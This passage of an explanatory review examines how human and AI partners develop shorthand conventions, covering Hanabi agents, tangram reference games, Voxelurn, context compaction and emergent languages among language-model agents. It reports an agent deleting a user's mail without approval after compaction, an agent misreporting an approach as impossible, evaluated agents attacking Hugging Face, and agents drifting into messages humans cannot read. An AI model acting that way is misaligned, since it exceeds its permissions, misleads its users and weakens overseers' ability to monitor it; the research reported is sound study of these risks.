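Fukushima and Puphal tested how much the agents depended on particular conventions by blocking certain plays. Whenever a level 5 agent was about to play a card immediately after a colour hint, the program made it take its next-best action. The average score over 1,000 decks fell from 24.10 to 22.07. But the hints were still useful, because the agents often played the card on their next turn instead. The share of plays on cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for these plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points, while they failed no more often than before.

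When the program blocked the agents from playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the overall gap shrank to 3.5.

The researchers also blocked the eight narrower situations that contributed most to the gap. Blocking any kind of play disrupts a game, so they compared the results with blocking random plays equally often. Blocking the most important situation lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. Blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77 total from blocking each one separately. The agents had no chance to retrain, so these figures probably overstate the lasting loss.

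A player who ignores a hint may act on it later, so an observer can't conclude that the hint had no effect. A designer also can't remove a convention just by forbidding its most common use.

### When partners read too much into a move

A convention can do harm if only one partner follows it. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, the level 5 agent kept playing cards straight after colour hints, though its partner had not meant them as instructions. It failed on 13.3% of these plays, compared with about 1% when it was paired with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, whereas two level 1 agents averaged 21.1.

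People may make the same mistake. Fukushima and colleagues analysed about 2,000 games from a 2017 study in which people played with one of three hand-written agents. Two of these agents chose hints to prompt particular actions. The third, called Outer, gave informative hints regardless of how the person would respond. With all three agents, people played cards that were predicted to fail about 40% of the time. These plays actually failed 14% and 18% of the time with the first two agents, but 34% with Outer. Two participants made over half of the plays, but the difference also appeared among people who had played with both kinds of agent. It probably arose because people treated Outer's hints as instructions.

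Tests with simulated people may miss such problems. Fukushima and Puphal trained an agent to imitate 1,700 human games. It learned to play cards after a colour hint, but its gap after colour hints about a different card was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people. An imitation of level 5 trained on a similar amount of data kept most of the original's pattern. Rare conventions seem to need more examples, so an agent that does well with an imitation of people may still misread real people.

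People don't judge such partners mainly by the score. In a 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, cited by Fukushima and colleagues, people preferred rule-based agents to trained ones although their teams scored about the same. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up study in which 241 people rated Hanabi agents for qualities such as trust and predictability. The team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with other kinds of agent, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves.

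Siu and colleagues conclude that training should discourage moves that look irrational to a person. One of the bad moves they counted was discarding a card the player knew was playable. Two agents could use such a discard as a signal, but a person who doesn't know the convention would see only a mistake.

### Separating the task from the partner

An agent that has learned one partner's conventions may have to learn the whole game again with the next. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to avoid this by dividing the agent's network into a task module, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module for each partner. The agent multiplies their outputs:

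πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) · pᵢ(a | z) ÷ Zᵢ

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s with partner i. The task module supplies g and a summary z of the situation, and the partner module calculates pᵢ from z. Zᵢ scales the results so that they add up to 1. Training also pushes g towards the average of what the agent does with all its partners.

Suppose there are four buttons and both players must press the same one. If only one button earns a reward, the agent presses it with every partner, and the task module learns to favour it. If two buttons earn a reward and half of the partners prefer each, the task module gives both a probability of 0.5. If the partner module then gives them values of 0.9 and 0.1, the final probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.1. With a new partner, the agent keeps what it knows about the task and mainly has to learn which of the rewarded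 buttons this partner prefers.

Shih and colleagues first checked whether people carry conventions from one task to another. Twenty-three pairs had five tries at a button game of this kind, then played a new version with the same partner. On their first try at the new version, they coordinated much better when a problem offered the same two good buttons as before than when it offered a different two.

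The divided network adapted to new partners faster than the alternatives in the button game, in a block-placing task and in a small, one-colour version of Hanabi. It could also reuse a partner's conventions when the researchers changed part of the button game or the block task. A convention can therefore be stored separately from the skill it supports, although the partner module is still a set of numbers that an outsider can't read. Most of the partners were programs with fixed behaviour, and the agent was always told which partner it was playing with.

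## What changes when a collaboration lasts for weeks and its shorthand is stored?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted about an hour or less. The people could remember how a name had come about, and the software could usually keep the whole session in the model's input. A team that works for two months with a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) can't rely on either. People forget, and some leave while others join. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and it has no record of earlier sessions unless it is given one.

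At the rate of forgetting in the simulations by Hawkins and colleagues, an exchange from 20 trials ago would count for about 1% as much as the latest, and partners would soon lose any name they rarely used. The researchers chose that rate for short games, so it may not hold over weeks. A written note doesn't fade like this, but it can outlast the explanation it depends on. Long collaborations store their shorthand in several places:

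- **Saved memory** consists of notes that an AI system writes about a user or project and reads in later sessions.
- **Instruction files** sit among a project's own files, under names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and tell a coding agent how to work there.
- **Summaries** replace older conversation when the context window fills up, a step that developers call compaction.

### From an explanation to a stored note

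In an invented example, a developer and a coding agent maintain an online shop's software. The developer explains which orders the agent may move to an archive, and the two of them call these "cold orders".

| Stage | What the text contains | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | "An order is cold if nothing has changed for 90 days and the customer has no open complaint." | The whole rule |
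| Later that day | "Archive the cold orders." | The whole rule, while the first conversation is still in the context window |
| Summary | "The user wants cold orders archived every night." | That cold orders belong in the archive |
| Instruction file | "Keep cold orders out of the sales report." | That cold orders exist and don't count as sales |

A month later, a new colleague asks a newer version of the model to archive last year's cold orders. Both take "cold" to mean "old", so they archive orders that still have open complaints. Like "sleeping bag" in the tangram game, the word gives no sign that it has a special meaning.

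The summary cannot help them. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, explains why. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, there can be two different histories for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂).

The developer mentioned complaints in history H₁ but not in H₂. Both histories produce the same sentence about cold orders, so a model with only that sentence cannot tell which history it came from. It would have to look elsewhere, such as in the code of the nightly archiving job.

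The meaning can also change after someone writes it down. If the developer shortens the limit to 60 days in a later conversation and nobody updates the note, the note will be wrong even for a reader who has the original definition.

### What summaries leave out

There is good evidence that summaries drop instructions, though the studies did not count how often they drop definitions of coined labels. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested agents on long tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying the original, and the prompt contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules and the tenth omitted about two.

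They also examined real sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as specifications of what to build. In the definition of a cold order, the 90-day limit describes what to build, while the exception for complaints is closer to an instruction about what to leave alone, so a summary may be more likely to drop the exception.

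Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover what it needs because its work remains on disk. This doesn't help with rules that exist only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which an agent managed a mailbox for a simulated user who never approved any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before the conversation was summarized, but deleted messages in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards. A reminder of the rule reduced this to 13, so the missing rule probably explains much, but not all, of the problem.

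A summary can also omit something because the agent never wrote it where the summariser could see it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which the agent, a small model called Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to do exactly what its user, another AI model, had asked. A summary then replaced the conversation before the agent had built anything. The agent went on to build a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

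Woolford and Suzuki reran the session from just before the summary. Without compaction, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. They also ran it 35 times with each of three compaction methods. Their own method, which keeps all of the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, preserved the decision about twice as often as either alternative. The agent had stated the decision only in its reasoning, which the standard summariser doesn't receive. A label that an agent coins and defines in its reasoning could lose its definition in the same way, but this was a single case and involved a decision rather than a label.

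Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends telling the model what to preserve in a summary. Under its suggested instruction, the model should state exactly whatever the partners agreed, keep names and exact wording, and stay close to the user's words, but it may condense its own explanations much further. If the developer defined "cold orders", the summary should keep the definition. If the agent coined the label and explained it in passing, the summary might keep the label and lose the explanation.

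### Notes, instruction files and new versions

A brief remark in conversation can become a stored instruction for later sessions. In one anecdote, Willison (2026), a software developer, told Claude Code in a single sentence to pass coding tasks to cheaper models where suitable, and it saved a memory file.

*Agent READMEs* (2025) covers 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 code repositories, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports a census of 22,854 popular repositories. According to the census paper, it is contested whether such files help agents. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which the files tended to reduce success on Python tasks and raised costs by over 20%. There seems to be no published count of how often these files use a project's own terms without defining them.

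Stored context might let people write less. *Codified Context* (2026) reports on 283 sessions over 70 days in a project with extensive stored notes. More than 80% of the 2,801 human prompts had 100 words or fewer, which is consistent with the notes replacing explanations. But that figure covers the whole period, so it can't show whether prompts became shorter as the notes accumulated, and many prompts might have been short without the notes.

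When a company updates its agent, most of the text around a user's note can also change while the note itself stays the same. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared the built-in instructions and tool descriptions that coding agents send to their models. Between the earliest and latest releases in the study, the size of a request grew 7.8-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.3-fold in Claude Code. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, by over 80% for more advanced models. There seems to be no evidence on whether a new version interprets an old note as the previous one did.

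### Voxelurn: a shared language with definitions

In the clearest measured case of people building a command language with a machine, the system was designed to avoid undefined labels. Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017), in *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, created Voxelurn, a program in which people type commands to build objects from coloured cubes. At first, it understood only a small core programming language with fewer than 100 grammar rules. For example, "select left" moved the selection to the left, and "repeat 3 [add red top]" stacked three red cubes.

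Users extended this language as they worked:

1. A user typed a command, and the program showed the results of its possible interpretations.
2. If the user accepted one, the program carried it out.
3. If it found no interpretation, or the user rejected them all, it asked for a definition made up of other commands.
4. If one of those commands was also new, the user had to define that too.

One user defined "add palm tree" as "brown trunk height 3", "go to top of tree" and "add leaves here". The first step meant "add brown top 3 times", which meant "repeat 3 [add brown top]" in the core language. Users could also build something first and name the sequence of steps afterwards.

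The program generalised from these definitions. When a user defined "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", it matched the words the two had in common and derived the rule

add C D times N → repeat N [add C D],

where C is any colour, D any direction and N any number. Someone could then type "add blue left times 5" without defining it.

Everyone taught the same system, so later users inherited what earlier ones had defined. Because this often gave a command several interpretations, the program ranked them with the formula

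p(d | x, u) ∝ exp(θ · φ(d, x, u)).

Here d is an interpretation of command x from user u, and φ lists its features, such as which rules it uses and who wrote them. θ contains their weights, which the program adjusted whenever a user chose a result. It could therefore learn that one person preferred another's definitions. The author with the most negative weight had defined many commands as single short words or symbols, which suggests that very terse shorthand was unpopular, or at least often not what people meant.

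Seventy people passed a test in the core language, and 42 of them built 230 structures over three days. They wrote 2,495 definitions, from which the program derived 2,817 rules. Some were abbreviations, such as "l" or "<" for "select left", and others named whole objects, such as "dancer" or "deer leg back". Commands that relied on the new rules made up 72.9% of all accepted commands and 85.9% of the last 10,000.

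These percentages cover only the commands for which users accepted a result, about 36,600 of the 64,000 or so they tried. Wang and colleagues also paid bonuses to people whose definitions others used, which probably encouraged sharing. They don't report how many of the last 10,000 commands used someone else's definitions. So the experiment shows that a group can switch within days to doing most of its work in a language it created, but not how much of that language each person took from the others.

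Every phrase could still be expanded into code because its definition consisted of commands the program could already run. If a command in the definition was ambiguous, the user had to choose one interpretation before the program saved the definition. Users also couldn't redefine the core language. Without that restriction, "red" could come to mean several colours, and the ambiguity spread to other phrases.

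A newcomer could therefore trace "add palm tree" to the exact steps. If the shop's software had worked like this, it would have rejected "cold orders" until somebody defined the term, and the exception for complaints would have remained in the definition. But the expansion shows only what the program does, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, the program failed to match the numbers in "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here" to the definition, so it could not generalise the phrase correctly to other sizes.

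Voxelurn's forerunner, SHRDLURN, worked without definitions. Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) tested it with 100 players in *Learning Language Games through Interaction*. The computer began with no knowledge of language. Players typed commands to move blocks and picked the intended result from a list, and the computer learned from their choices. Each game took about an hour and produced a separate language. Many players shortened their commands, for example from "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". One player used "the" in each of the first 20 commands and in none of the last 75.

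The computer stored what it learned as numerical weights that linked words to actions, so a command could work for the wrong reason. A player might use "pos 1" and "pos 4" for the first and fourth positions, while the computer linked "pos" to the rightmost block and treated "pos 1" as an exception that meant the leftmost. Both commands would select the right block, so the player would not notice the difference until they needed a block in the middle, and an outsider had no definition to check.

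### Do people's messages get shorter over weeks?

Large studies of chat logs don't show people shortening their messages in general. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individual habits changed little. Sentences became slightly longer, with a 6–10% rise in the researchers' measure of complexity.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined 7,955 users of a public chatbot service from 2023 to 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it, and counted the different types of each. In a user's first message of each session, the number of types rose roughly as follows:

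types of request ≈ 0.645 · i + 0.898

types of phrasing ≈ 1.004 · ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

where i is the number of sessions. By the 20th session, these formulas give about 14 types of request but only three or four types of phrasing. Users did not converge on each other's phrasing, and they began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The names in the tangram game followed a similar pattern, but this study shows only the user's habits. A habit becomes a convention in Lewis's sense only if the model also comes to expect it.

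A much smaller study, *PAIR* (2026), did find that messages got shorter. People talked to a companion agent for two weeks, and the number of characters they wrote per turn fell by 4.3% a day. At a steady rate, that would make messages about 44% shorter on the last day than on the first. One participant deliberately used as few words as possible while keeping the necessary context. Another shared less because the agent's advice had become repetitive. Messages can therefore get shorter because the partners understand each other better or because the person is losing interest.

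None of these studies followed a name for the same thing from one session to the next, as the tangram experiments did. Chat logs mix old topics with new ones that need a full explanation, so names could get shorter even if the average message does not. *SWE-chat*, with almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts, might allow a better test, although the developers in it are early adopters who chose to share their logs. No one appears to have published an analysis of whether their prompts get shorter over weeks.

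Evidence on private vocabulary in long chatbot relationships is also limited. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) tracked signs of emotional use, including pet names, among heavy users active on at least 14 days. Most trends were flat or falling, though some users showed increases. A pet name may be an ordinary endearment like "darling", so these counts don't show how often people and chatbots invent words that only they understand.

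### Labels in an agent's reports

An agent that works alone for hours can coin labels that are new even to a user who has worked with it for weeks, which makes the user an outsider to that shorthand. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after long sessions the model may write dense shorthand and refer to reasoning the user never saw. It suggests telling the model to write its final report for a reader who saw none of the work, and to avoid "labels you made up earlier".

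The guidance is good evidence that the developer considers this a problem worth correcting, but it gives no figures for how often the problem occurs. It may also be less common in newer models. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as using little unexplained jargon, although its prose is sometimes denser. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists final reports as a topic in the separate guide to the current model, Claude Fable 5.2.

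Labels can also end up in the work itself. In *When Prompt Labels Leak Into Code*, Varela (2025) gives one developer's anecdote about using the word "ultrathink" to make Claude Code analyse a problem more deeply. The agent then put a shortened form, "ultrathin", into function names and comments. Anyone who later reads that code will find a label from a conversation they never saw.

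## How much of a pair's shorthand can an outsider understand?

An outsider who hears everything two partners say can usually follow most of it, but not as much as the partners do. Schober and Clark measured the difference in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). While a director and a matcher worked through a set of pictures, other people listened to the conversation and tried to pick out the same ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, summarise the results:

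| Listener | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matcher, who could talk to the director | Nearly 100% |
| Overhearer who listened from the first round | About 80% in the first round, about 90% by the fourth |
| Overhearer who started with the third round | 68–73% |

An overhearer gets the same words as the matcher but can't influence them. When the matcher is confused and asks a question, the director keeps explaining until the matcher finds the picture. The overhearer may have found it long before, or may still be looking when the partners move on.

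People who started with the third round did worst, even when they could pause the recording, so lack of time doesn't explain their mistakes. By then the partners were using names they had explained in the first two rounds. Being unable to ask questions lowered an overhearer's accuracy by about 10 percentage points by the fourth round, and missing the beginning lowered it by roughly another 20.

These comparisons suggest a simple way to measure opacity:

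opacity = partners' accuracy − outsiders' accuracy

Measuring how opaque a description is requires both the matcher's accuracy and the outsiders'. If a description is so vague that the matcher finds the right picture only 70% of the time and outsiders find it 65% of the time, it is poor but hardly opaque, because outsiders do almost as well as the matcher.

### New readers of finished games

When partners meet someone new, they return to long explanations, as if a stranger could not understand the short names they used with each other. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested whether strangers can understand such names in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*. They ask whether the names are like "rizz", teenage slang that older people can't decipher, or like "roundabout", which someone from another region can work out. They call a phrase opaque if its usual meaning is far from the thing it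 refers to.

Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Schaefer that already gave some reason to expect "roundabout". Partners in the experiment tried to conceal their meaning from overhearers, who could often identify the pictures anyway.

The descriptions came from an earlier collection of online games, in which groups of two to six people typed descriptions of the same 12 tangrams to each other over six rounds. New readers saw the messages about one figure and tried to pick it from the 12. They then learned whether they were right and earned five cents for a correct choice.

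In one experiment, 60 people each read 60 of these exchanges, half from the first round of a game and half from the last. They chose the right figure 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky. If every reader who didn't understand had picked at random, the share of descriptions they understood would be

(0.62 − 0.083) ÷ (1 − 0.083) = 0.59.

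The true share is probably lower, because a reader who half understands a description can rule out some figures before guessing.

Boyce and colleagues report most of their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are

odds = chance of being right ÷ chance of being wrong,

so an accuracy of 62% gives odds of 0.62 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.6. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. For descriptions from the last round compared with the first, it was 0.77, with a credible interval from 0.53 to 1.10, so there may have been no difference at all. Another 60 people then read descriptions from a wider range of games, and the ratio was 0.64, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.85. If readers understood 65% of first-round descriptions, these ratios would imply 59% and 54% for the last round. The partners' names had become harder for strangers, but not by much.

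Readers' accuracy depended more on which figure was being described than on who was reading. Some tangrams look so much like one thing that most pairs probably describe them in similar ways. Readers also did better on descriptions the original matchers had understood, with odds ratios of 3.33 and 2.39 in the two experiments. Some of the readers' mistakes were therefore the director's fault, and a measure that counts only outsiders' errors would overstate how opaque the names were.

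In other ways, the experiments made the names look clearer than they would be to someone reading a stranger's chat log. Readers knew the answer was one of 12 figures on the screen, so even a vague phrase could be enough to identify it. Without the figures, "stair climber" could refer to many things. The partners also used ordinary English words, and readers could see any questions the original matchers had typed about the figure. Boyce and colleagues point out that other pictures might give different results, since all the games used the same 12.

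### Does it help to read from the beginning?

The readers in those experiments read exchanges from different games. Boyce and colleagues then had 196 people each read all 72 exchanges from a single game, either in their original order or shuffled. To make the test harder, the researchers chose ten games in which the partners had shortened their descriptions a lot, used unusual names and still understood each other well.

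Reading in order raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 2.2. Having been a matcher in the original game raised them by a further factor of 4.35. To see what such ratios mean, suppose that someone reading in shuffled order is right 60% of the time. The figures for the other two people follow from the ratios (here 2.24 for order, from the analysis that included the original matchers):

| Person | Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy |
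|---|---|---|
| Reads the game in shuffled order | 1.5 | 60% |
| Reads the game in order | 1.5 × 2.24 = 3.4 | 77% |
| Took part in the game | 3.4 × 4.35 = 14.6 | 94% |

The advantage of having taken part is probably somewhat inflated. Boyce and colleagues picked games with accurate matchers, so any comparison with readers favoured the matchers. The researchers acknowledge that the matchers may also have tried harder or taken more time than the readers.

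In Schober and Clark's experiment, missing the beginning seemed to hurt understanding more than being unable to ask questions, whereas here taking part mattered more than order. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Schober and Clark's late overhearers never heard the first two rounds, while the people with the shuffled games eventually read everything. They might see "ice skater" first and the full explanation ten exchanges later, in time for the next mention. The factor of 2.2 therefore measures the benefit of reading the history in order, and the benefit of having it at all is likely larger.

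Readers in both groups also improved with practice. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 2% with each exchange, or roughly fourfold over a game. Feedback after every answer must have helped, since it let them learn what a name meant even if they had missed the explanation. Someone who reads a log at work seldom gets it.

Boyce and colleagues mention two other studies in which context helped. Murfitt and McAllister (2001) found that new listeners understood descriptions better in their original order than in reverse. Hawkins and others (2023) found that people understood exchanges from one game better than a mixture from ten. An outsider with the complete log of a collaboration is therefore much better placed to understand its shorthand than one with only the last few pages.

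### Can a model stand in for the outsider?

Recruiting dozens of strangers to read a team's messages is slow and expensive, so it would be useful if a model could take their place. The model would have to make mistakes similar to people's, because a worse reader would flag names that people understand, and a better one would fail to flag names that confuse them.

Boyce and colleagues tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They gave it each description with the 12 tangrams and converted its scores into probabilities:

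P(k) = exp(sₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sₖ is the score for tangram k, and the sum covers all 12. CLIP chose the correct tangram 31% of the time. It tended to favour certain tangrams whatever the description, perhaps because tangrams are rare in the captioned images it was trained on. The researchers trained a small network to correct the scores, which raised accuracy to 55% on descriptions not used in training.

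To check whether the corrected model had trouble with the same descriptions as people, they showed 61 people a sample of 217 descriptions that ranged from very easy to very hard for the model. The correlation was 0.33, so the model's probabilities accounted for only about 11% of the variation in people's accuracy. CLIP also did better with short descriptions than with long ones, while people found long ones no easier or slightly easier. A team that relied on CLIP might shorten its explanations, thinking this made them clearer.

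The corrected model was also not quite an outsider, because for the later comparisons Boyce and colleagues used a version trained on the whole collection, including the descriptions in the test. It had therefore learned how people tend to describe these 12 figures. It still did worse than people who read the games in shuffled order, and it had no access to earlier messages.

Wang and colleagues gave their models the history as well. They used recordings from 2001 in which ten pairs of students had matched photographs of dogs and of baskets over four rounds each, without a mistake. The collection had never been published, so the models could not have seen it in training. For each round, a model read the whole transcript, looked at 13 numbered photographs and listed in order the ten that the director had described. It did this for consecutive rounds within one conversation, starting from the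 first, second, third or fourth.

Of the seven models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had average accuracies of 45.8% to 76.5%, depending on the round and the photographs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 4.4% and 42.8%, where guessing would have scored about 8%. None of the seven improved consistently as it read more rounds from the same pair, whereas human overhearers in the 1989 experiment improved from about 80% to 90%.

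The models had one advantage over those people because they could see the whole transcript of a round before choosing anything. But Wang and colleagues compared the models with the original matchers, so the gap reflects both the models' weakness and the disadvantage any overhearer has. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025) varied how much history people and models received and whether it was relevant. It also concludes that reference games with abstract pictures remain difficult for models.

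All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Pairs of GPT-5.5 copies have since done very well at the basket game, though as partners rather than overhearers. A current model might cause the opposite problem by understanding shorthand that would baffle a person. The experiments with teams of models give some reason to expect this.

### What happens when all the partners are machines

In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues studied when language models stop using English with each other. In their main task, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent is with the patient and can report its symptoms, which appear as sounds and colours, but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another agent, a doctor, knows the medicine but has to rely on the first agent's reports. The patient gets worse while they talk, so the agents have reason to keep messages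 short. In a Schmidt Sciences post, *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026), members of the team explain that the agents can't run code or reach anything outside the simulation unless the researchers allow it.

According to the news report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), AI agents in one experiment began in plain English, but over several rounds an instruction shrank from a full sentence to "@D8fB". The agent receiving it still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide anything.

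Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a new language needed three things:

- **Pressure to be efficient.** In the Veyru task, time spent on messages harms the patient.
- **A chance to talk afterwards.** Between rounds, the agents could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.
- **A strong model.** Weaker models did not invent a language of their own.

The need for pressure fits the results from the tangram games, where copies of GPT-5 barely shortened their descriptions unless told to. Those games had no discussions between rounds, but these agents could use theirs to agree on a code deliberately. The students in the classic experiments let names develop without announcing them. An outsider with a record of the agents' discussions might find definitions there, as long as the agents were still using English in them.

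Once a language existed, new agents, even weaker models, could learn it just by taking part. A model that joins such a team later might therefore follow messages that no person can read, which would make it a poor substitute for a human outsider. The new agents' success also suggests that the meaning could be recovered from how the messages were used. But a model can keep thousands of messages in its input, so people might not be able to do the same.

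Emergence, an AI company in New York, observed agents in a much looser setting. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that the company placed ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents could visit more than 34 locations, read real news and use over 120 tools. They also had an economy and a reputation system, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

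In some worlds, the share of messages that people could not understand rose sharply within days:

| Model | Share of messages that people could not understand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Close to 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole experiment |

The world that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

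Researchers worked out what some of the expressions meant. GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times to mean that someone had checked for a signal and confirmed there was none. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. In the mixed world, "cold read" appeared 1,472 times and meant a check by someone with no stake in the result.

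The percentages are difficult to interpret because an open-ended society, unlike a tangram game, has no right answer against which to check a reader's understanding. The figures therefore depend on what the people who read the messages thought they understood. SmarterArticles attributes the judgements to human reviewers and describes much of the conversation as impenetrable on a first reading. Someone who learned what "cold read" meant might then understand many messages that had made no sense before.

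There is also no matching figure for the agents themselves. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent two decades studying how groups agree on names, notes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that some of the messages contained technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. If the other agents couldn't have explained such a message either, it was empty talk rather than shorthand, and people missed nothing by failing to understand it. In the Veyru task, by contrast, an agent that misread an instruction would give the wrong treatment, so good results are evidence that the partners understood each other.

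Baronchelli adds that Emergence ran each world only once. The difference between 55% for Gemini and under 5% for Qwen could therefore reflect how one group of agents happened to develop rather than a lasting difference between the models. As of late September 2026, Emergence had not released the full transcripts, which others would need in order to check its analysis.

### Compressed English or a new language?

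The title of Fernández de Lis's article suggests that the agents wanted to exclude people. Baronchelli objects that nobody has shown that the Emergence agents hid anything on purpose or invented an entirely new language. SmarterArticles likewise argues that their phrases are compressed English rather than a cipher. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". This sounds like nonsense to anyone who doesn't know that a cold read is an independent check. It means that the paper went through three of these checks and improved each time.

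The argument is weaker for another of its examples, a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". SmarterArticles explains that demurrage is a charge for holding on to an asset and that "ghosted" is everyday internet slang. A reader who knows both words still can't tell what the valve is or what the agent proposed to do with it. Fernández de Lis reports that the researchers couldn't decipher the phrase either. Outsiders can't understand a message, even one written in English words, if the words' combined meaning depends on an earlier conversation.

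The objection is weakest against GlossoGen. A string like "@D8fB" contains no English word, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the agents' languages as compositional and morphologically productive. The agents could combine parts into larger messages and form new words from existing pieces, as English speakers form "unclickable" from "click". A fixed list of abbreviations would not allow this. The agents may have started from English, but the result has some of the main properties of a language.

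Whether outsiders can tell that they don't understand the shorthand matters more to them than whether it counts as a language. Nobody who sees "@D8fB" will think they understand it, but "cold read" already has a familiar meaning (an actor's unrehearsed reading of a script), as does "sleeping bag" in the tangram game, so an outsider can misread either without noticing. Reviewers who report which messages they can't follow would miss such misreadings, so Emergence's percentages may be too low in this respect, even if they are too high in others.

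The agents that shared a message board during OpenAI's evaluations, and used it to attack the company Hugging Face, adopted shorthand that an outsider can partly understand. Baronchelli lists "HOLD", "VETO", "owner" and "STOP" among their terms. An outsider can guess roughly what "VETO" does, but would need the history to know which agents could use it and whether the others had to obey.

### What makes shorthand opaque

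The best predictor in the tangram games was how unusual a description was. Boyce and colleagues compared the meanings of descriptions numerically, much as Hawkins and colleagues had done, and calculated how similar each one was, on average, to others from the same kind of game:

typicality(u) = average of cos(u, v) over the other descriptions v

Here cos(u, v) is higher when two descriptions have more similar meanings. Readers were much better at identifying a figure when its description was typical, with odds ratios of about 12 and 15 in the two experiments. These ratios can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, which compared two conditions, because typicality is a continuous scale. Their intervals are also wide, and the analysis was not planned in advance. But typicality mattered even more for last-round descriptions, and the CLIP-based model showed the same pattern. Outsiders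 will find it fairly easy to follow a pair that calls a figure "ghost" when several other pairs do too, but not a pair that has moved on to a private joke.

How partners communicate affects how far they move from ordinary meanings. In some of the games, one person did all the describing, matchers could type freely and everyone's choices were visible. In others, the describer changed each round and matchers could reply only with four emoji. Descriptions from the restricted games lost less clarity by the last round, and may have lost none. In games with an intermediate level of communication, strangers found late descriptions from groups of six easier to understand than those from pairs. A name that five listeners must understand probably can't depend as much on what two people happened to say to each other. The closest collaborations, in which two partners can discuss everything, may therefore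 produce the names that are hardest for outsiders to understand.

Outsiders who have missed the earlier conversation understand even less, as Schober and Clark found with overhearers who began listening late. Missing that history matters most when the phrase itself gives few clues to its meaning. An outsider can fairly easily guess the meaning of "the ledger remembers", which agents used about 5,000 times to warn that others would hold past actions against them. SmarterArticles traces the phrase to an agent running on a Mistral model, and Mistral's world was among the most readable. Agents can evidently coin a phrase and repeat it thousands of times without becoming hard to follow.

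Outsiders can sometimes understand short messages. Message length made no clear difference to readers' understanding in one of Boyce and colleagues' experiments and only a small difference in the other. People who want to save effort can stop at a name such as "ice skater", because a code would save them a few keystrokes at most and they would have to memorise it. Language models with the whole conversation in their input don't have to memorise a code, so continued pressure to be brief can push them to replace even the shortest English phrase with one. *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes a method that applies such pressure deliberately. Several models invent compact notations for reasoning, and the program keeps those that lead to correct answers with the fewest tokens (the small units of text that models process), whether or not people can read them.

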